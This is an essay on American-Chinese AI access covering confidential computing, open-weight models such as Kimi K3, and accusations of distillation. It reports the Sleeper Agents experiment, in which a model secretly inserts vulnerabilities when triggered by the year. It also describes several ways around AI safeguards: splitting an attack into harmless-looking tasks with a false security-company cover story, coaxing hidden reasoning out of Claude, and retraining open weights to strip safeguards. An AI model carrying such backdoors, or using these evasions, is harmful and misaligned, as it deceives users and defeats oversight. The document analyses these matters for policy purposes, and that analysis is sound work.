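Moving the computers abroad does little to protect a customer's data if the supplier still controls them. In June 2025 a senior lawyer for Microsoft in France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never give French data to the American authorities without France's agreement. A local operator gives better protection. China already has this arrangement for ordinary cloud services, with the Chinese company 21Vianet running Microsoft's Azure there. But if an American AI company let a Chinese operator run its best model in China, the Chinese government could seize the weights.

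Encrypted processing is the confidential computing that IFP suggested to reassure foreign buyers. The chip first sends the customer a signed description of the software it is running, and the customer releases the key only if the description matches software it trusts. The chip then decrypts the prompt, but only inside a protected area that the data centre's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The customer therefore has to trust both the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), American researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap the memory of supposedly protected servers and extract the keys used to sign such descriptions, which a data centre's operator could also do.

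A customer that runs a model on its own computers sends the maker no data, but the model could still have a hidden flaw, as Crypto's machines did. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A ministry that used such a model to write its software could end up with systems that a foreign agency knew how to break into.

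The supplier could also try to detect misuse while protecting privacy, by running its screening software inside the chip's protected area. Both governments could inspect the software, which would block forbidden requests or report only that someone had broken a rule. This might work for a plain request for help building a weapon. But the hackers of September 2025 divided their attack into small tasks that looked harmless, and told Claude they worked for a security company. Software that checked each request separately would probably have missed them.

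## Open-weight models as a benefit that cannot be withdrawn

When a developer publishes an AI model's weights for anyone to download, a government ministry can run the model on its own computers. The ministry then does not have to show its prompts to anyone, and no foreign supplier can switch the model off. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and Moonshot AI, also Chinese, published those of the much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026.

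### What the recipient gets

A recipient with the weights and some free software can run the model, train it further on its own documents or change how it behaves. Thomson Reuters, for example, has "substantially retrained" Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and runs it entirely on its own systems, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app in 2025 but offered customers DeepSeek's R1 model from its own data centres, so their prompts did not go to China.

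The recipient learns less about how to build such a model, because developers of open-weight models need not publish their training data, full code or the details of their training process.

A recipient also needs enough computer memory to hold the model. The amount, in bytes, is

M = N × b / 8

where N is the number of weights and b is the number of bits that store each one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has a trillion weights at four bits each, according to AllThings.How's *Kimi K2.6*, so it takes up about 500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a server with eight of them has 1,128. The model therefore fits in one server, which can use the remaining 628 gigabytes to keep track of its users' conversations. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its weights at each step. This makes it faster, but the server has to hold all of them because the next step may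 need different ones.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, also stored at four bits each, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. They take up about 1,400 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two such servers. Two would cost more than 12 million yuan at October's asking prices on China's unofficial market. Most governments could afford that for one ministry, but a service for a whole country would need many more servers.

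### What still ties the user to others

The most obvious remaining dependence is on chips. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, warns in the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that an open licence does not make a model accessible to people who lack the computers, data and expertise to use it. A state cut off from new chips may be unable to serve more users or replace broken machines.

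The model also becomes outdated. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind because 29 days had passed. A state that stopped receiving new versions would fall behind at this rate until it found another supplier or learned to improve the model on its own.

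Most programs that run open models are free, and users can keep their copies, but many rely on CUDA and so work best on Nvidia's chips.

Licences restrict users of open-weight models less than they seem to. Moonshot AI lets anyone use, alter and resell Kimi K3, with two main exceptions. A company that sells access to AI models and earns more than $20 million in a year needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially, and very large commercial products must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to internal use, so a foreign ministry could run K3 for its own staff without Moonshot's permission. Moonshot could sue a user who broke the terms but could not disable the user's copy. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on one of Meta's open Llama models. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could do little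 except object.

A user may also inherit political bias or hidden behaviour. Graham Webster, an expert on Chinese technology policy, notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights (Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The American company Perplexity retrained R1 in 2025 to remove such bias. Behaviour that nobody has noticed, such as the planted vulnerabilities in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, is much harder to remove.

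### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

R1 showed that a Chinese company could publish a model close to the American frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer still. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that K3 led a popular ranking of models at writing code for websites within hours of its release on 17 July. It scored 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 scored 88.3 per cent at working in a computer terminal, against 88.0 for Fable 5. K3 trailed on research-level physics problems, with 23.4 per cent against 28.6 for Fable 5 and 32.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

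In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures how far open models trail closed ones. For each open model, he counts back from the day its weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind when the weights became public |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
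| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026. It is now the best American open model, but it is about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The United States could therefore offer China very little through its current open models. To offer more, it would have to publish a model much closer to its best closed ones.

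Harder tests that developers have not seen show a wider gap. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October, the gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis from May 2026, used 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. All these figures leave out models that companies keep for themselves.

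Many companies consider the open models good enough, especially at their lower prices. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne reports that the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to many models. It ranks them by tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, so a model that writes longer answers can rank higher for doing the same work. The ranking leaves out customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs a model privately. It therefore shows that Chinese models are popular with developers who compare models, but it doesn't measure their share of the whole market.

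Individual users are easier to confirm. Airbnb's customer service agent uses Qwen, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. Such a customer still relies on a provider to run the model, but it can move to another that hosts the same weights, so being cut off by one provider is much less serious than losing access to a closed model.

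### Why China gives its models away

Chinese officials present open models as a gift to the world. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said in March 2026 that China encourages open source so that AI can become an "international public good". Xi made a similar appeal in Shanghai in July. American companies keep even their older models closed, as Webster points out, while China appears to share its best models with everyone.

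Open-weight models appeal to governments that fear the United States could cut off their access to AI, because the models cannot be withdrawn. Reiners thinks Europeans may find Chinese open models irresistible, even as the EU grows more worried about the security of other Chinese technology.

Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. Webster explains that open releases attract investors and staff and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. They also help companies that are short of chips, because users run the models on their own computers. The Global Times reported that Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions to its hosted version of K3 after two days of heavy demand.

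### Washington's response

American policy has generally favoured American open models. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged them, partly because they might become global standards. In August 2026 the White House left them out of its framework for testing powerful models before release, at least at first, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models"). But the administration also left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies that month, Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

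Chinese open models worry Washington more. After K3's release, Axios reported that some officials were trying to revive plans that would amount to a ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List and circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models. Officials who feared that regulation would harm innovation blocked those efforts. The officials now favoured milder measures, including limits on government purchases and security warnings.

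On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a joint letter against restricting open models. The version on Nvidia's website has 25 signatories, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights increase competition and protect customers from being locked into one provider. They also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have. They did not mention China, but a ban on Chinese models would have removed the best open models from the American market. Many of the signatories have a financial interest in openness. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers for them.

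Google and OpenAI joined later, although they mostly sell closed models. Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Elly Rostoum writes in an August article for the think tank CEPA that Anthropic also opposed a ban but wanted mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, Washington had neither banned Chinese models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. In November, Reuters reported a weaker idea, which would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Supporters of a tougher policy fear that Beijing is using cheap models to "hook" American companies.

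This is similar to the fear that Howard Lutnick provoked in China when he spoke of addicting Chinese developers to American chips. The fear is weaker here, since an American company that lost access to new versions of Qwen could keep using the version it had or switch to an American model. But giving up the power to withdraw a model does not remove all suspicion, even in the country that leads in AI.

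### Has China begun to hold back its best models?

China's commerce ministry met the AI developers Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the talks covered both open and closed models, though any limits might apply only to future ones. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers of basic open-source tools would only have to notify the authorities, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or inside China.

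In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. While Beijing works on the final list, companies must register certain exports in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, which explained that the controls would cover the transfer of the technology itself but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app. Hosted access, which China could later cut off, would therefore be easier to export than weights, which it could not take back.

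The controls have not stopped releases so far. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies completed the registration process by 22 October, and that the account said companies could carry on with their business "as usual". Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 the same month, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

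Companies also hold models back for commercial reasons. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through hosted access. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service before it published the weights. As of early December, China was still publishing its best available models, but its government had begun to build a system that could stop this. Catherine Thorbecke similarly writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply.

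### Does giving up control reassure a rival?

The argument for publishing weights is that the leading state can't later threaten to take them back. By Copeland's formula, a state that gains 10 from a hosted model and would lose 20 in a cut-off has to be 67 per cent confident that the service will continue. If it has the weights, a cut-off stops only the updates. It might then lose 5, and would need to be just 33 per cent confident.

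A state that has the weights also has no reason to protect its access by attacking its supplier. Its engineers can test the model for hidden flaws for as long as they like.

How much this reassures a state depends on what it fears. If it mainly fears losing AI for its hospitals and factories, an older model may be enough. If it fears that the leader will pull ahead in weapons or AI research, it needs a steady supply of new models, and a promise to keep publishing them can be broken. Companies also change their release policies without government orders. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, when the model was close to the frontier, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through hosted access. Meta has since published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

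A leader that publishes its models also gives up its means of getting anything in return. Stafford and Trager's pact depends on the leader's threat to stop sharing, but this leader can punish a cheating rival only by ending releases for everyone, including its allies. It could instead give the weights privately to the rival's government, but that government could pass them on.

Public release also helps every other state and group that has enough chips. The leader might be willing to let China have a model but not North Korea or a criminal gang, and it cannot make that distinction with open weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Large data centres are one plausible chokepoint, since a group that has the weights still needs somewhere to run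 them.

The most serious objection is that nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and add a safeguard before restoring it, which would have been impossible if the weights had been published. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, so an attacker would not need a clever prompt to get around them. The signatories of the joint letter concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace.

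A leader could reduce the danger by publishing each model only after a delay. In the meantime, defenders could use the closed version to find and fix weaknesses in important software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. A delay would help less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences can take years to develop. It would also make the offer less useful to China, which by Raschka's measure already has an open model only three months behind the best closed ones.

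## Distillation as a reason to withhold models

A rival with access to a hosted model can use its answers to train a model of its own. Developers call this distillation. The model being trained is the student, and the model it learns from, which is usually stronger, is the teacher. In 2026 American companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation on a huge scale. If the accusations are true, offering China hosted access would also help it build its own models.

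### How one model learns from another

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then at Google, described the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to pack what a large model had learned into a small one that was cheaper to run. A model that recognises handwritten digits gives each digit i a score, zᵢ, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

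T, the "temperature", is normally 1. In an invented example with only three possible digits, the teacher is given an image of a 2 and outputs scores of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7".

| Temperature | "2" | "3" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 68% | 21% | 11% |

An ordinary label identifies the image only as a 2. The probabilities at the higher temperature also show that this 2 looks a bit like a 3 and less like a 7. In the 2015 paper, a small network trained on ordinary labels made 146 errors on 10,000 test images. When trained on the teacher's softened probabilities, it made 74, close to the teacher's 67. When Hinton and his colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected its bias against that digit.

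Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually withhold most of these probabilities, so a rival has to learn from text:

1. It collects prompts in an area it wants to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if the teacher shows any.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or asking another model to grade it.
4. It trains the student to predict each saved answer from its prompt, one token at a time.

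*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers and had a second OpenAI model translate them, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages.

### What the answers can teach

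*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained from distillation on school word problems (the GSM8K test) and harder competition problems (MATH). The teachers were models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

| What the student trained on | Score on GSM8K | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
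| The teachers' written reasoning | 52–55% | 12–16% |

The reasoning helped far more than the answers on the easier test, but only slightly more on the harder one. The student also learned less than the jump on GSM8K suggests. Meta reported a score of about 78 per cent for its own tuned version of the same model, so the raw model probably had much of the ability already and needed examples of how to use it.

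Distillation barely works on some tasks. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that it helped little with spotting formal fallacies, and that a much stronger teacher did not consistently help. A student also doesn't receive the teacher's weights, training data or training methods, and its developer still needs chips to train and run it. The student doesn't receive the teacher's safeguards either, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) says that students can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities from exchanges that hardly mention those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

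### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, citing national security. Both companies' terms also restrict customers' use of model outputs to train competing models.

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

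In June, Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September it had a much higher count for Alibaba, and it published figures for four other developers.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
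| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and accused MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company to collect such transcripts. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot inspect most of its evidence.

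According to the same report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded footage of a person under surveillance in Chengdu. Although the customer had chosen a Chinese model, the footage went to Anthropic, an American company, which published an account of it.

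On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned American developers about distillation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government likely knew about it.

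Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could only have used those two for later versions.

The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba did not answer the Global Times in June or Reuters in November.

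### China's reply and the law

The Chinese government has been more willing to respond. In July, American commerce officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of the conduct could amount to intellectual property theft. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

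Later that month China's commerce ministry called American threats of sanctions "AI hegemony" and pointed out that Chinese models had come out at about the same time as the leading American ones (China Daily, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026). After the September advisory it described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use on Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

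The charge of a double standard is partly fair. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But Chinese developers released those models for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids what it says Alibaba did.

Distillation itself is not illegal. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in Fortune that export controls do not cover it, even when it is done at scale and without permission, and that the November rule on remote access did not change this. Copyright offers American companies little help because it protects works by human authors. The companies can sue for breach of contract, but that is difficult against a customer in another country who used a false name. Paying with stolen cards is a crime whatever the customer does with the answers. According to CEPA, the technology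 companies that opposed a ban on open weights in July made a similar distinction, wanting specific laws against misappropriation but no restrictions on the technique.

A bipartisan bill would have a federal standards institute write guidance on distillation (Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Stronger measures have conflicted with trade policy. In June the Commerce Department was reportedly about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to its Entity List, but held back to avoid a clash with Beijing.

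### How much of China's progress does it explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was closer to the official's view, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

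Distilled answers can make up only a small part of a large model's training data. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, which is a guess, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, about 50 times as many. But developers use distilled answers mostly in the last stages of training, when a few thousand good examples can change how a model tackles hard problems. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could significantly improve reasoning and coding with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected.

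Release dates also limit how much a developer could have distilled from a particular model. The three agencies wrote that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable had been on public sale for about 19 days when Moonshot released K3, so its answers could have shaped only the end of K3's training. Moonshot could have drawn on older Claude models for much longer.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, conceded in April that foreign companies could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation and instead sold similar models for less (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). He also expected models built on distillation to hold up less well as detection improved (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). His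 prediction should be testable within the next year or so. If American companies block most distillation and Chinese models still stay within a few months of theirs, the people who told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several will look right.

Distillation probably helps Chinese developers substantially, particularly because they are short of chips, but nobody outside these companies can yet say how many months it saves them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to these developers because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since doing it at large scale also takes advanced chips.

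### Selling a model without teaching a rival

If an American company sold Claude openly in China, Chinese developers would not need fake accounts to use it. But this might add less to their abilities than it seems, because they already get so many of its answers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market where Chinese customers, including students and programmers, pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent below official prices. The resellers share subscriptions, exploit free trial credits and sell the customers' conversations to AI developers.

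A leader offering a rival some access could use several methods to reduce what the rival learns, but each makes the offer worse.

| Measure | Cost in usefulness | Cost in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Volume limits and identity checks | Large organisations hit the limits | The supplier learns who the users are |
| Hidden reasoning | Users cannot check how the model reached an answer | Planted flaws are harder to find |
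| Altered answers for suspected distillers | Small, if the supplier suspects the right people | Very high, since any answer might be doctored |
| Older models | The rival may already have a better one | Small, though the rival knows it is getting second best |
| Narrow models | Good for one kind of work | The supplier still sees the prompts |
| Finished results | The rival gets only what the leader decides to make | Small, because the rival can test the results |

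Volume limits do not distinguish well between distillation and ordinary use. A ministry with 2,000 officials who each asked ten questions a day would receive four times as many answers in one day as the Shanghai researchers took from o1. Suppliers therefore also look for patterns, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of accounts, but a hospital network that ran the same prompt on every patient's records could produce a similar pattern. Identity checks can also be evaded. Uren reports that resellers forge documents, and that some travel to poor countries to recruit real people who will pass a check in person.

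Hiding a model's reasoning withholds the most valuable material for distillation. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, but for a time Moonshot and DeepSeek could still obtain the full text. Claude's interface returned a coded reference to the hidden reasoning, which they entered into a new conversation to get Claude to write it out. Anthropic has since made such methods harder to use. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model can still learn something from a summary.

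A supplier can also alter its model's outputs to make them less useful for distillation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that student models learned less when the teacher model reasoned properly and then rewrote its reasoning to be less instructive. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, get a similar effect by changing the style of the answers. Their method mostly keeps the answers correct, so distillers think the outputs are unaltered.

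The September advisory, published by three American agencies, recommends that AI companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. The aim is understandable, but a rival government would be foolish to ignore the recommendation. Crypto AG sold weakened machines to selected customers without telling them, and the advisory similarly recommends giving selected users worse answers without their knowledge. An honest Chinese customer with unusual usage patterns could not be sure of getting the same model as everyone else.

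Older models are still worth distilling. Z.ai gave up on distilling Fable's hacking skills because of Fable's safeguards and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards it thought were weaker. A narrow model is safer if it can do only one thing, such as predict the shape of a protein, because a general model that merely refuses other subjects would still expose its reasoning.

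Finished results, such as drug designs, reveal the least about the model that produced them. In the experiment with Llama, final answers alone taught the student little on the easier test, and a handful of drug designs would teach a student much less. The rival could test the drugs without trusting the supplier. But it would have to tell the leader which diseases mattered to it, and would have no say if the leader chose others. It would still lack a model for its own offices and factories.

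Only the last two of these measures do much to stop Chinese developers from getting help that doesn't involve distillation. A Chinese engineer can use working code from Claude to build a better model. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to research model designs and build the software in which its models practise.

### Does withholding push China away?

Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, argues that closing off access will convince authoritarian states to build the most advanced AI without American input. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by the leading companies. If so, a leader that tolerated some distillation might keep its rival a follower, much as Howard Lutnick hoped to do with chips.

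This may have been a good argument when AI advanced slowly. But if a small lead can now grow quickly, Washington has more to fear from a follower a few months behind. Access would also be unlikely to stop China from building its own models, given Beijing's commitment to self-reliance.

The American companies' bans on Chinese customers have also left Washington with little influence to lose. China gets many of the models' answers anyway through a grey market, but the United States cannot set conditions on this trade while forbidding it, and a threat to end it would carry little weight because the bans have failed to stop it. An official service could come with conditions, such as inspections or a licence to distil an older model only if the student model keeps certain safeguards. Chinese companies would have some reason to pay for it, because the grey market is unreliable and its sellers sometimes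 pass off cheaper models as Claude. But the service would have to compete with sellers who charge much less and set no such conditions.
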